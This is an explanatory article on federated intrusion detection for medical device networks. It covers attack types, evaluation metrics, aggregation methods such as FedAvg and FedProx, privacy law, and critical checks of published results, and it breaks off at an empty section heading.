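# Federated learning for intrusion detection in healthcare Internet of Things networks, and its vulnerability to adversarial attacks

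## What is a medical device network, and how does software spot an intruder in it?

The Internet of Medical Things (IoMT) consists of networked medical devices, such as patient monitors, infusion pumps and wearable sensors, and the gateways and servers they exchange data with. An intrusion detection system, or detector, is software that watches network traffic or device behaviour and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Many recent detectors are machine-learning models, which need more examples of attacks than a single hospital is likely to have on record. Federated learning can help with this shortage by letting several hospitals train one shared model, exchanging model updates while each keeps its own traffic data. However, this gives every participant, honest or not, some influence over the detector that all of them use.

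### From the bedside to the server

A clip on a hospital patient's finger measures blood oxygen and sends the reading to the bedside monitor by Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio protocol for devices that run on small batteries. The monitor displays the reading and sends it over the hospital's Wi-Fi to a gateway, the local machine that connects a group of devices to the rest of the network. The gateway collects the ward's readings, does some initial processing and forwards them to the hospital's servers or a cloud service. Software there stores the readings and shows them to nurses and doctors. *AI-driven security solutions for IoMT devices* (Hentous, Merlino and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain in general terms, from sensor through gateway to cloud and clinical application.

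For the stretch between gateway and server, many such systems use MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. The sender publishes each message under a topic, say "ward 3, bed 12, oxygen", to a central program known as the broker. The broker then passes the message to every program that has subscribed to that topic. A monitor therefore needs no list of who wants its readings, which keeps its own software simple. The weak point is the broker: if it stops, every subscriber stops receiving. (Real hospitals are messier than this sketch. Plenty of monitors use a cable, or a manufacturer's own protocol.)

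These devices are hard to defend, in large part because of their age. In *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities* (2022), reprinted by Memphis Medical News (2022), the FBI warned that the hardware often stays in service for 10 to 30 years, while the manufacturer may support the software for as little as a couple of months. IMDRF (2023), a forum where national medical device regulators coordinate, calls a device "legacy" if patches or updates cannot adequately protect it against current threats. Some legacy devices had state-of-the-art security when they were new, but the threats have since changed.

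Even when a critical security patch exists, hospitals take 491 days on average to apply it to their equipment, according to Siemens Healthineers figures reported by Hodson (2026) in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*. The company has a research contract to speed up patching, so it has some interest in reporting a large number. But its explanation is plausible. It says security teams are short-staffed and clinical staff postpone updates for fear of disrupting their work.

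Unlike desktop computers, which can run antivirus software, medical sensors have too little processing power, memory and battery for many standard protections, as Hentous and colleagues point out. An implant may have to run for years on one battery. The devices also come from many manufacturers and have different specifications, so one security product rarely works on all of them.

Clinical habits also leave hospitals more exposed. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium told Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that ward workstations stay logged in for an entire shift. Hospitals also give clinicians "break-glass" access to records, where the system lets them in first and someone audits the access later. Both arrangements make sense when a delay could kill a patient, but they also help an intruder who has reached the ward.

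Network detection is appealing because a detector at the gateway, or on a tap that copies passing packets, can monitor dozens of devices without any software on them. It may reveal that another machine has begun to probe an old infusion pump, though it does not repair the pump.

### What attackers do there

A convenient catalogue of network attacks comes from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC IoMT dataset 2024*, a collection of traffic that researchers recorded in a laboratory with 25 real and 15 simulated medical devices. They launched 18 attacks, which they sorted into five classes:

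- **Denial of service (DoS)** floods a device or server with more traffic than it can handle, from one machine.
- **Distributed denial of service (DDoS)** does the same from many machines at once.
- **Reconnaissance** maps the network before an attack. A ping sweep finds which machines are switched on, a port scan finds which services they offer, and further scans identify operating systems and known weaknesses.
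- **Spoofing** means posing as another machine, for instance to receive the traffic meant for it.
- **MQTT attacks** aim at the broker, with malformed messages or with floods of connection requests and published messages.

The team also ran a denial-of-service attack against Bluetooth Low Energy devices. Other attacks target the device itself. Hentous and colleagues list tampering with its firmware (its built-in software), draining its battery with repeated tasks, and injecting false readings. These attacks can be very dangerous yet barely visible in the traffic. For example, a message with a false glucose value may have the same size, timing and destination as one with the true value.

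The 18 attacks do not include ransomware, which hospitals have most reason to fear. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand money for the key, often after copying the data. A detector trained only on the Canadian recordings would have no examples of ransomware to learn from. At best, it might flag the scanning that some intruders do beforehand.

Such a gang attacked the University of New Mexico Health System on Monday, October 26, 2026. The system sent ambulances to other hospitals and cancelled appointments at its more than 30 clinics, according to ABC News' *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (2026). It runs the only Level 1 trauma center in New Mexico, so for a time the state had no emergency department able to treat the most serious injuries. The diversion lasted about two hours, Greig (2026) reported in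 *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, and staff received an alert to unplug all desktop computers and take mobile devices off the Wi-Fi. Two days later everything was running again, and the university said it had paid no ransom.

The extent of the attack is disputed. A new gang named BYOD claimed to have reached 36,000 machines, but health system officials said the attack had affected only end-user devices and no core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). Greig's *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (2026) reports that the gang then apologized and offered the decryption keys for free, saying it had not known that the machines helped patients, but kept the stolen data. If that is true, attackers can disrupt an emergency department without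 knowing that their target is a hospital. The incident does not show that a learned detector, federated or otherwise, would have stopped the attack.

The Health Management Academy, a US membership organization for health systems, counted at least 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care at American hospitals between January 2022 and September 2026 (Van Alstin, 2026, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*). Staff switched to paper in 58 of these attacks, postponed surgery, treatment or appointments in 28, and diverted ambulances in 26. The number of attacks did not rise steadily, with 11 in 2022, 21 in 2023, 13 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and eight in the first nine months of 2026.

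The true number is higher, since the Academy could include only attacks whose effects on care became public, and it left out attacks on hospitals' suppliers. Hospitals can be slow to name a cause. *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) reports that the hospital diverted ambulances during a server outage in November 2026 without saying whether an attack was behind it. The FBI's tally is far larger, at 460 ransomware attacks on US health care in 2025 alone (American Hospital Association, 2026), but it covers the whole sector and counts attacks whether or not they disrupted treatment.

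Most of these cases began with ordinary computers rather than medical devices such as infusion pumps, but both share a network. When the WannaCry ransomware spread worldwide in May 2017, it infected 1,200 diagnostic devices and disrupted 81 hospitals of Britain's National Health Service, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Many of the devices ran versions of Windows that no longer received patches.

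### How a detector decides

The oldest method is signature detection. Security staff or vendors list the patterns of known attacks, such as particular sequences of bytes, and the software compares traffic with the list. The method makes few mistakes on these attacks but misses any that are not on the list.

Anomaly detection software builds a baseline of normal behaviour and raises an alarm at departures from it, so it can catch an attack that nobody has described before. It is also prone to false alarms. Boateng, Mim and colleagues (2026) note in *Application of AI in Cyberattack Detection* that even slight deviations from normal can trigger such a detector, and that hybrid systems try to combine the strengths of both methods by using signatures for known threats and anomaly detection for the rest. Anomaly detection suits medical devices better than office computers because a bedside monitor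 sends much the same messages to the same server all day, whereas an office worker's activity is less predictable. But no baseline covers every borderline case, and an emergency on a ward can make legitimate traffic look abnormal.

Supervised classification needs labelled examples of both normal traffic and attacks. During training, the model predicts a label for each example, compares it with the correct label and adjusts its internal parameters to reduce the error. After many repetitions, it can sort new traffic into classes such as "benign" or "port scan". The model works best on the kinds of attack in its training data, just as a signature list works best on the attacks it contains, but it can also recognise variations that an exact match would miss.

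Researchers use these terms loosely. In a structured review of intrusion detection for medical systems, Weber found that most researchers had chosen an anomaly-based approach. But the overview *Attack Detection for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* counts supervised learning as anomaly detection, so a paper with "anomaly" in its title may well describe a classifier trained on labelled attacks.

What the model receives is seldom the raw traffic. Software first condenses each exchange between two machines into a flow, a row of numbers that summarize it. The Canadian dataset has 44 such columns, including packet rates, packet sizes, protocols and the share of packets that carry certain flags. (The names can mislead. The column "Duration" has a median of 64 and a maximum of 255, which fits the hop counter in a packet's header much better than a length of time.) Here is an invented flow with five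 features of that kind:

| Protocol | Packets per second | Share with SYN flag | Share with ACK flag | Average packet size (bytes) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 19,800 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 54 | SYN flood |

A device sends a packet with the SYN flag to open a connection and one with the ACK flag to confirm that it has received something. Thousands of tiny requests per second with no confirmations indicate a SYN flood, in which an attacker opens so many connections without completing them that the target has no room for real ones. A monitor that reports oxygen readings would send a few packets per second, most of them with the ACK flag. A classifier finds such differences by itself, across all the columns at once.

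The labels in the last column are reliable in the laboratory because the researchers launched the attacks themselves and know which traffic was theirs. They are less certain in a working hospital, where somebody has to decide what each flow was, or a program has to guess, and whoever controls that step controls what the model learns.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows, of which 100 belong to attacks. A confusion table sets its verdicts against the truth:

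| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack flows (100)** | 80 | 20 |
| **Benign flows (9,900)** | 99 | 9,801 |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers:

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all verdicts was right? | (80 + 9,801) / 10,000 | 98.8% |
| Precision | What share of alarms was real? | 80 / (80 + 99) | 44.7% |
| Recall | What share of attacks did it catch? | 80 / 100 | 80% |
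| False-positive rate | What share of benign flows set off an alarm? | 99 / 9,900 | 1% |

The detector's high accuracy means very little, because network traffic is usually harmless and accuracy depends mostly on the most common kind of traffic. A program that never raised an alarm would classify all 9,900 benign flows correctly and score 99.0%, slightly better than the real detector, while missing every attack.

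The false-positive rate can also make a detector look better than it is. This detector's rate is only 1%, but benign flows are so numerous that more than half of its alarms are false. On a network with a million benign flows a day, the same rate would produce 10,000 false alarms. Preuveneers told Zorz that hospitals have learned that people work around controls that get in their way. Staff who face that many false alarms will soon ignore the real ones.

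Macro-F1 is less misleading than accuracy when attacks are rare. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. For the attack class above, it is 0.57. For the benign class, where recall means the share of benign flows that the detector left alone, it is 0.99. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.78, and gives the 100 attack flows as much weight as the 9,900 benign ones. The program that never raises an alarm scores 0 on attacks and therefore only about 0.50 overall. With many classes, a rare spoofing attack likewise counts as much as a flood that makes up half the dataset. Benchmark datasets can be very lopsided, so a model with a published accuracy above 99% may still miss a rare attack entirely.

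All these scores hold only if nobody tampers with the training and attackers don't try to hide, and an adversary can violate either condition. Poisoning corrupts the detector during training through false data or false model updates. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the attack traffic until the detector classifies it as benign.

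## How do hospitals train a shared detector without pooling their traffic?

Each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own traffic and sends the resulting changes to a server, which averages them into a new shared model. This cycle is called a round. The experiments below ran for three to a hundred rounds.

### One round of training

Before they start, the hospitals have to agree on the input columns, the labels and the structure of the model. Busnel and Lavaur, in *Federated Learning and Network Security*, a tutorial on shared intrusion detection, note that a server cannot directly average models with different structures. The server then creates a first model, often with random parameters, and the rounds begin:

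1. The server broadcasts the current parameters to the participants.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own flows. It usually goes through its records several times before it reports back, which saves communication.
3. Each hospital returns an update, meaning the difference between the parameters it received and the ones it ended up with. (Some systems send the new parameters instead. The server knows what it sent out, so this amounts to the same thing.)
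4. The server combines the updates with a formula, the aggregation rule, and the result is the model for the next round.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which researchers at Google introduced. It weights each participant by its number of records:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here K is the number of participants, n₁ is the number of records at the first one, and w₁ is the value that a given parameter has there after local training. Suppose three hospitals have trained, and look at a single parameter:

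| Hospital | Records | Share of all records | Value after training | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| **New shared value** | | | | **0.35** |

A plain average would have been 0.5. The weighted average is closer to hospital A's value because A has most of the records. Averaging the updates gives the same answer. If the shared value was 0.3 at the start of the round, the three updates are −0.1, +0.2 and +0.5, their weighted average is +0.05, and the new value is again 0.35. The server repeats this calculation for each of the model's parameters, which may number in the thousands or millions.

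The server never sees the records, so it normally has to rely on the hospitals to report how many they have. It also can't tell why C's value is so high. C may have seen an attack that the others have not, mislabelled its data, or lied, and FedAvg treats all three cases the same way.

### A few hospitals or thousands of devices

Busnel and Lavaur call a federation "cross-silo" if it joins a small number of organisations, each with its own servers and staff and a lot of data. These organisations can usually take part in every round. A "cross-device" federation joins thousands or even billions of phones, wearables or sensors. Each device has little data, and many are offline at any given time, so the server picks a subset for each round.

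A group of hospitals is normally cross-silo, so each member has a lot of weight in the average. Hospital C supplies a tenth of it in the example above, while one wearable among 10,000 would barely change it. A hospital may also use its gateways as participants, but these are less dependable than a data centre. *Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection for Cyberattack Detection in Healthcare IoMT Networks* (Kirch, 2026) reports a simulation of a cross-silo medical federation in which some participants ran out of time or computing resources and failed to finish training.

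With a single server, the whole federation stops if that server fails. Some designs use no server, and others use several layers of servers. In a layered medical federation, a gateway might average the updates from the devices on its ward, a hospital server might average the results from its gateways, and a cloud server might average the results from the hospitals. Most messages then travel only a short distance.

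Adding layers of servers does not change the result if every layer averages once per round and passes on the record counts. Suppose hospitals A and B report to a regional server. The server computes (6,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.5) / 9,000 = 0.3 and sends this to the cloud with a count of 9,000. The cloud adds hospital C and gets (9,000 × 0.3 + 1,000 × 0.8) / 10,000 = 0.35, the same as before. The result differs only if the lower servers do something else, such as running several rounds of their own before they report upwards.

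### When hospitals see different traffic

Hospital A may own mostly infusion pumps and have recorded floods against its MQTT broker, while hospital B has wearables and has recorded port scans. Their data are then uneven, or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). Local training pulls A's copy of the shared model towards floods and B's towards port scans, and the average of the two copies may detect neither well. Longer local training tends to make this worse because the copies drift further apart before the server averages them.

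To study this, experimenters usually take one public dataset and divide it among imaginary hospitals. The most common method is a Dirichlet split. For each class of traffic, a program draws random shares that add up to one and hands out the records accordingly. A single number, alpha, controls how lopsided the shares are. Here is what a draw might look like for 1,000 port scans and three hospitals:

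| Alpha | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Typical deviation from an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 310 | 340 | 4 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 620 | 330 | 50 | 30 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 990 | 10 | 0 | 41 percentage points |

The three splits are invented, but the last column is calculated. With K participants, the variance of one participant's share is (1/K)(1 − 1/K) / (K × alpha + 1), and the column gives the square root of this, the standard deviation, for K = 3.

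A Dirichlet split of one dataset is convenient because other researchers can repeat it at the same alpha, but it varies only how much of each class a hospital has. Port scans at hospitals A and B still come from the same laboratory recording. Real hospitals also differ in their devices, software and working habits, so even their benign traffic would look different, and the split cannot reproduce that.

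Two well-known methods try to limit the drift. FedProx adds a penalty, (μ/2) × ‖w − w_shared‖², to the error each hospital minimises during local training. The penalty grows with the distance between the local parameters and the shared ones. If a hospital's error for one parameter is ½(w − 0.8)², training without the penalty would set that parameter to 0.8. With a shared value of 0.3 and μ = 1, the penalty moves the result to 0.55, halfway between the two. A larger μ keeps the local model closer to the shared one, but the local model then learns less from the hospital's own data.

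SCAFFOLD instead corrects the direction of each training step. Each hospital keeps an estimate of the direction in which its own data usually move the model, and the server keeps the average of these estimates. At each step, the hospital subtracts its own estimate from the step and adds the average. This should cancel the part of the step that is specific to that hospital's data, but the participants must exchange these estimates as well as the model.

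Gad, Fadlullah and Fouda (2025), in *A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems*, compared the three methods on CICIoT2023, a dataset of 33 attacks in a laboratory network of 105 ordinary Internet of Things devices. In the even version, five participants each received a random mix of all attacks. In the uneven version there were seven participants, and each had only one category of attack, such as spoofing or reconnaissance, along with some benign traffic. The best accuracy of each method over 100 rounds was:

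| Method | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.33% | 28.88% |
| FedProx | 93.29% | 71.88% |
| SCAFFOLD | 96.16% | 18.78% |

FedAvg's collapse is plausible, since giving each participant a single attack category makes the data about as uneven as it can be. It also makes sense that FedProx's weakest penalty worked best on even data and its strongest on uneven data. However, the values of μ in the paper's description of the experiment are ten times those in its results.

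The SCAFFOLD results are harder to believe. Gad and colleagues report that its loss on even data was zero throughout, and say this needs investigation. Cross-entropy, the loss they used, is zero only if the model is always right and completely certain. A model with 96% accuracy is sometimes wrong, so there is probably a mistake in the code or the measurement. I would not conclude from this experiment that SCAFFOLD is worse than FedAvg on uneven data.

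Kirch tested other remedies on medical data, including the Canadian dataset, with a Dirichlet split at an alpha of 0.5. One of them, FedAdagrad, changes only the server's side of the round, where the server tracks how much each parameter has moved so far and takes smaller steps with those that have moved a lot. When the detector had to identify the type of attack, FedAdagrad reached an F1 score of 0.77 and FedAvg 0.63. Unlike macro-F1, these scores weight each class by its size. When the detector only had to separate attacks from normal traffic, both methods scored about 0.95. Kirch concludes that adaptive methods beat FedAvg on uneven data in both tasks, but the thesis's table has FedAvg marginally ahead on the second. FedAdam, a related method, scored only 0.56 on this second task, so replacing FedAvg with a more elaborate method can also make a hospital's detector worse.

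Another approach is to train several models instead of one. In *Hybrid clustering-guided federated learning for robust intrusion detection*, García-Sáez, Ruiz-Villafranca and colleagues have each gateway send a short statistical summary of its data along with its update. The server groups gateways with similar summaries and trains one model per group, plus a general model for gateways that fit no group. The team tested alphas from 50 down to 0.1 on three Internet of Things datasets. The reported improvement in F1 over standard methods is up to 19.9% in the abstract but up to 12% in the introduction.

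In the first round, however, the summaries contain averages of clusters of actual traffic records, which reveal more about a hospital's network to the server than an ordinary update is meant to.

### The first designs

Training separate models goes back to one of the earliest federated detectors, *DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018), a system for home networks with one model for each type of device. A smart plug has few functions and behaves as repetitively as a bedside monitor, so a model that covers only smart plugs can learn their normal behaviour closely. Each home's gateway identifies its devices, downloads the matching models, retrains them on local traffic and returns the results to a central service. The service uses FedAvg to average each model only with others for the same type of device.

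DÏoT needs no examples of attacks. It converts each packet into a symbol based on seven characteristics, including its direction, length, flags and the time since the previous packet. A neural network then estimates how likely each symbol is, given the 20 before it, much as a phone's keyboard predicts the next word. A packet counts as anomalous if its estimated probability is below 1%, and the gateway raises an alarm if more than half of the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous.

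The researchers collected traffic from 33 consumer devices, none of them medical, and infected five with Mirai, malware that takes over poorly secured devices and uses them to flood targets with traffic. DÏoT flagged 95.6% of the attack windows and raised no false alarms during a week-long test with 14 devices in real homes. A single model for all devices caught slightly more, 97.2%, but would have raised about eight false alarms a day. DÏoT was much weaker at detecting infected devices that were waiting for commands, catching a third of those cases after more than an hour on average.

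Federated training reduced detection only slightly, from 95.60% to 94.07% when the same data was divided among 15 participants. It mainly helped gateways with little data of their own. The models needed just under 25 hours of traffic to stop raising false alarms, or about two and a half hours from each of ten gateways.

These results may carry over to bedside monitors, but a week without false alarms in a few homes doesn't show that a busy ward would have none. DÏoT also relies on devices being uncompromised when they first join and on no attacker controlling the gateway. A later backdoor attack didn't need to control the gateway because it used compromised devices behind it.

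At about the same time, in the master's thesis *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems in Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schneble (2018) developed a detector that runs on patients' phones. The phones collect readings from body sensors and train the model, and a hospital server averages the results. In *Attack Detection Using Federated Learning in Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schneble and Thamilarasu group patients by age, illness and medication, because a reading that is normal for an elderly patient with an irregular heartbeat may be alarming in a healthy young one. Their server uses a plain average, which would give 0.5 in the three-hospital example.

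Schneble and Thamilarasu reported 99.0% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 1.0%. But the detector examined vital signs, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and the attacks were changes the researchers made to half of the test samples. The test didn't measure how well the detector catches port scans or floods, though such a detector might catch false readings that are usually hard to see in network traffic. Going from one patient to eight raised accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. They also warned that poisoning could corrupt the shared model.

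### Do extra layers make the training safer?

In *Federated Intrusion Detection In NG-IoT Healthcare Systems*, Siniosoglou, Sarigiannidis and colleagues (2021) proposed a medical federation with several layers of aggregation, which they said would make training more secure. They presented two generative adversarial networks (GANs) for the detector.

A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces fake records and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, so as each improves, the other has to improve too. "Adversarial" in the paper's subtitle refers to this contest. It does not mean that the system withstands a human adversary or that the researchers attacked it.

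*Generative Adversarial Networks for Distributed Intrusion Detection in the Internet of Things* (2019) shows one way to use a generator and discriminator pair as a detector. After successful training, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the generator's fakes from real data, so its output for normal data is close to one half. An output near 0 or 1 signals an attack. Each device keeps its own discriminator, so detection no longer depends on a central machine.

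Siniosoglou and colleagues report that their federated models detected intrusions better than conventionally trained ones. But a federation that is accurate when every participant is honest can still fail when one cheats. In the arithmetic above, if hospital C sends 8.0 instead of 0.8, the shared value jumps from 0.35 to 1.07, whether or not A and B report through a regional server.

Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, compared a single-server federation with federations that had one or two further layers of servers between the participants and the central server. They used images rather than network traffic, and up to ten of the 100 participants were malicious. The layered federations recovered better from crude attacks, such as random label flips or updates with the sign reversed, but the one with the most layers was notably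 vulnerable to backdoors. The danger was greatest when the malicious participants were within reach of two regional servers at once, which gave them more than one way to influence the average.

Some of the layered federations' resilience may come from additional training rather than the layers. Their lowest servers ran 40 and 120 rounds in total, compared with 20 for the single server.

Each additional server also gives attackers another target. An attacker who controls a ward's gateway could replace the combined update of all its devices, and a cloud server that receives only the combined update cannot check the individual ones. Defences designed for a single server may not fit this arrangement, and in a York University thesis, Gouge (2025) found that research on protecting layered federations was still limited. On this evidence, a hospital might choose layers to save bandwidth, but not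 to protect against attacks.

### Does the law forbid pooling?

Papers on federated detectors often say that privacy law leaves hospitals no choice. Two such statements go further than the laws themselves. Kirch writes that data-protection laws "prohibit the transfer of sensitive raw data", and Busnel and Lavaur say that federated learning "ensures privacy compliance with regulations such as HIPAA and GDPR" (the main US health privacy law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation).

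HIPAA's Privacy Rule protects health information held by a hospital or one of its contractors if the information identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to do so. This can include traffic records. The rule no longer restricts sharing if the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including IP addresses, device serial numbers and exact dates connected with a patient, and knows of no other way to identify anyone from what remains.

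Hospitals can sometimes share identifiable data too. The rule allows a contractor to combine data from several hospitals for analyses that relate to their "health care operations", a term that covers general administration. Lawyers would have to determine whether this extends to training an intrusion detector.

The GDPR has a wider scope, since it covers any information about an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Breyer* (2016) that even an IP address that changes from one connection to the next can be personal data, if the organisation that holds it has legal means of identifying the user. Recital 49 of the regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest that can justify processing personal data, as far as this is strictly necessary and proportionate. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a public hospital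 may need a different legal basis. Data that reveal a patient's health have stricter protection under Article 9, and none of its exceptions mentions network security.

The risk to patients' privacy therefore depends largely on what the records contain. The invented SYN flood record in the previous section would be hard to connect with a patient because it held only a protocol and some packet statistics. But a record showing that a glucose sensor at a particular home address sent data at 3:12 a.m. suggests that someone who lives there has diabetes. Detectors can often do without the revealing columns. García-Sáez and colleagues, for instance, removed IP addresses from their data before training.

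Federated learning does not exempt a hospital from data protection law. Training on personal data is processing under the GDPR even if the data never leave the building, and the model updates can reveal something about the records used to compute them.

The better legal argument for federated learning is that the GDPR requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose. If a federation detects attacks almost as well as a pooled dataset would, as DÏoT did in its test, a hospital will struggle to show that pooling identifiable traffic is necessary. Even anonymous traffic can show an intruder which devices a hospital owns and which run outdated software, so hospitals also have a practical reason not to share it.

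## How well do these detectors work, and how far can the test scores be trusted?

The newest federated detectors classify more than 99% of records correctly when the training and test records come from the same laboratory. Detectors with nearly perfect scores have done no better than guessing on traffic from another network. None of the studies in this section tested a detector in a working hospital.

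### What the datasets contain

Few researchers can get traffic from a hospital, so most train and test their detectors on public recordings of laboratory networks. Three of these recordings have a medical focus: the Canadian dataset (usually called CICIoMT2024), IoMT-TrafficData from the Polytechnic of Leiria in Portugal, and WUSTL-EHMS-2020. Papers on medical networks also use general datasets such as Edge-IIoTset and Gotham 2025.

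| Dataset | Contents | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| CICIoMT2024 | 25 real and 15 simulated devices, 18 attacks | Yes |
| IoMT-TrafficData | Medical and ordinary devices, simulated attacks over Bluetooth and IP networks | Some |
| WUSTL-EHMS-2020 | Network traffic with a few vital signs, intercepted and falsified messages | Yes |
| Edge-IIoTset | More than ten types of sensor, 14 attacks | A heart-rate sensor, among sensors for soil, water and flames |
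| Gotham 2025 | 78 emulated devices in a smart city | None mentioned |

Even in CICIoMT2024, many of the devices are consumer products for home use. *A Tsetlin Machine-driven Intrusion Detection System for Next-Generation IoMT Security* (2026) lists a baby monitor, a sleep ring, a heart-rate armband and a ring that measures blood oxygen. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded some of the normal traffic in its laboratory, overnight when it was empty and at other times while researchers used the devices. A hospital ward with patients, nurses and decades-old equipment would produce different traffic.

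The institute's own statistics suggest that floods dominate the dataset. In at least three-quarters of the records, the average packet is 54 bytes or smaller, and 54 bytes is the length of a TCP packet that contains only headers. A device that reports readings has to send some data, so most of these records are probably floods or scans.

### FedMamba-IoMT

In *FedMamba-IoMT*, Al-Sharo, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest scores for a federated medical detector, in enough detail to check them. Their detector is a small neural network of a type called Mamba, which processes a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary. Transformers, the usual choice for sequences, compare every item with every other, so the computation they need grows with the square of the sequence's length. A traffic record is a row of numbers, so the team splits it into groups of 32 columns and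 feeds them to the network in order.

The system also has its own aggregation rule. Half of a participant's weight depends on its share of the records, as in FedAvg. The other half depends on its loss, a measure of its model's error, on validation data:

weight = ½ × n / (sum of all n) + ½ × (1/loss) / (sum of all 1/loss)

Here is the rule applied to the three hospitals from the previous section, with invented losses:

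| Hospital | Share of records | Loss | Share of 1/loss | Weight | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.8 |

The new shared value is 0.40, compared with 0.35 under FedAvg. Hospital B has half as many records as A but now counts for about as much, because its model made smaller errors. (Participants report their own losses, so a dishonest one can claim a low loss to gain influence.)

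The team divided each of three datasets among ten simulated participants, using a Dirichlet split with an alpha of 0.5. Six participants took part in each of 50 rounds, and the team repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. These are the average scores with honest participants and no added privacy noise:

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIoMT2024, 19 classes | FedAvg | 98.91% | 96.52% |
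| | FedProx | 99.21% | 97.11% |
| | FedMamba | 99.52% | 97.89% |
| Edge-IIoTset, 15 classes | FedAvg | 98.83% | 96.91% |
| | FedProx | 99.12% | 97.45% |
| | FedMamba | 99.47% | 98.12% |
| Gotham 2025, 8 classes | FedAvg | 98.20% | 94.11% |
| | FedProx | 98.55% | 94.73% |
| | FedMamba | 98.90% | 95.38% |

On CICIoMT2024, the new rule cuts the error rate from 1.09% to 0.48%. Macro-F1 is lower than accuracy throughout because rarer or subtler attacks are harder to identify. On the Gotham data, the detector scored an F1 of 0.994 on denial-of-service attacks but only 0.813 on password-guessing attempts, which it confused with network scans and malware downloads.

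The Mamba network probably contributes little to the high scores. A plain three-layer network reached 98.74% on CICIoMT2024. Al-Sharo and colleagues attribute their lead over a Transformer to Mamba's handling of sequences, but a CICIoMT2024 record has 46 columns and becomes a sequence of only two items. A Gotham record has 27 columns and becomes a single item, so there is no sequence to process, yet the lead was largest on Gotham (0.28 percentage points). The team calculates that Mamba is more efficient than a Transformer only for sequences longer than 16 items.

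Either the paper's parameter count or its description of the model is also wrong. The paper gives a total of about 135,000 parameters, but with the dimensions it lists, the input and output layers of the four Mamba blocks alone need 393,216 weights (98,304 per block).

More strangely, the ten seeds rank in exactly the same order by accuracy on all three datasets, from seed 1024 at the top to seed 2048 at the bottom, with the same two seeds tied for seventh place. A seed determines random choices, such as the model's starting parameters. Reusing seeds might make results slightly similar across datasets, but it should not put ten runs in the same order on medical devices, industrial sensors and a simulated city. FedMamba's lead over FedAvg on CICIoMT2024 is also remarkably steady, between 0.59 and 0.63 percentage points in every run. The team doesn't explain either pattern. Until another group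 reproduces the runs, the exact margins and the extremely small p-values calculated from them deserve little weight.

### From 73.3% to 99.52%

*CICIoMT2024* (Dadkhah, Carlos Pinto Neto and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Canadian dataset. According to Al-Sharo and colleagues, the original team's neural network identified the correct class, out of 19, only 73.3% of the time. The two teams probably used different tests, so the improvement of 26 percentage points in two years may be less impressive than it looks.

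The plain network in Al-Sharo and colleagues' comparison also did far better than 73.3%, so a better network can't be the main reason. The classes may explain part of the difference. Twelve of the 18 attacks form pairs that differ only in whether a flood comes from one machine or several, such as a DoS and a DDoS SYN flood. The dataset has no column for the senders' addresses, so the attacks in each pair look much alike. A detector that recognised every flood but guessed within each pair would be excellent at separating attacks from normal traffic but mediocre at naming them. HCLR-IDS, another system in Al-Sharo and colleagues' survey of earlier work, shows this pattern, with 99.58% accuracy on two classes and 77.73% on all 19.

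A newer model may be able to tell the pairs apart because of how the researchers divided the data. The Canadian institute supplies separate capture files for training and testing, but Al-Sharo and colleagues describe an 80/20 split that keeps the class proportions the same in both parts. If they drew individual rows at random, rows from the same flood ended up in both the training and test sets. The model could then learn the speed of one recorded flood and recognise it by that speed in the test, which would not help it detect a flood launched with different settings.

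The teams may also have used different inputs. Al-Sharo and colleagues list MQTT-specific columns among the most important for CICIoMT2024 and discuss an "MQTT brute force" class, but the institute's description of the dataset includes neither the columns nor the class. The team could have extracted the columns from the raw captures, but that would not explain the extra attack class.

Running FedMamba-IoMT on the institute's own split would show how much of the improvement is real. Al-Sharo and colleagues do not report such a run.

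### Other systems above 99%

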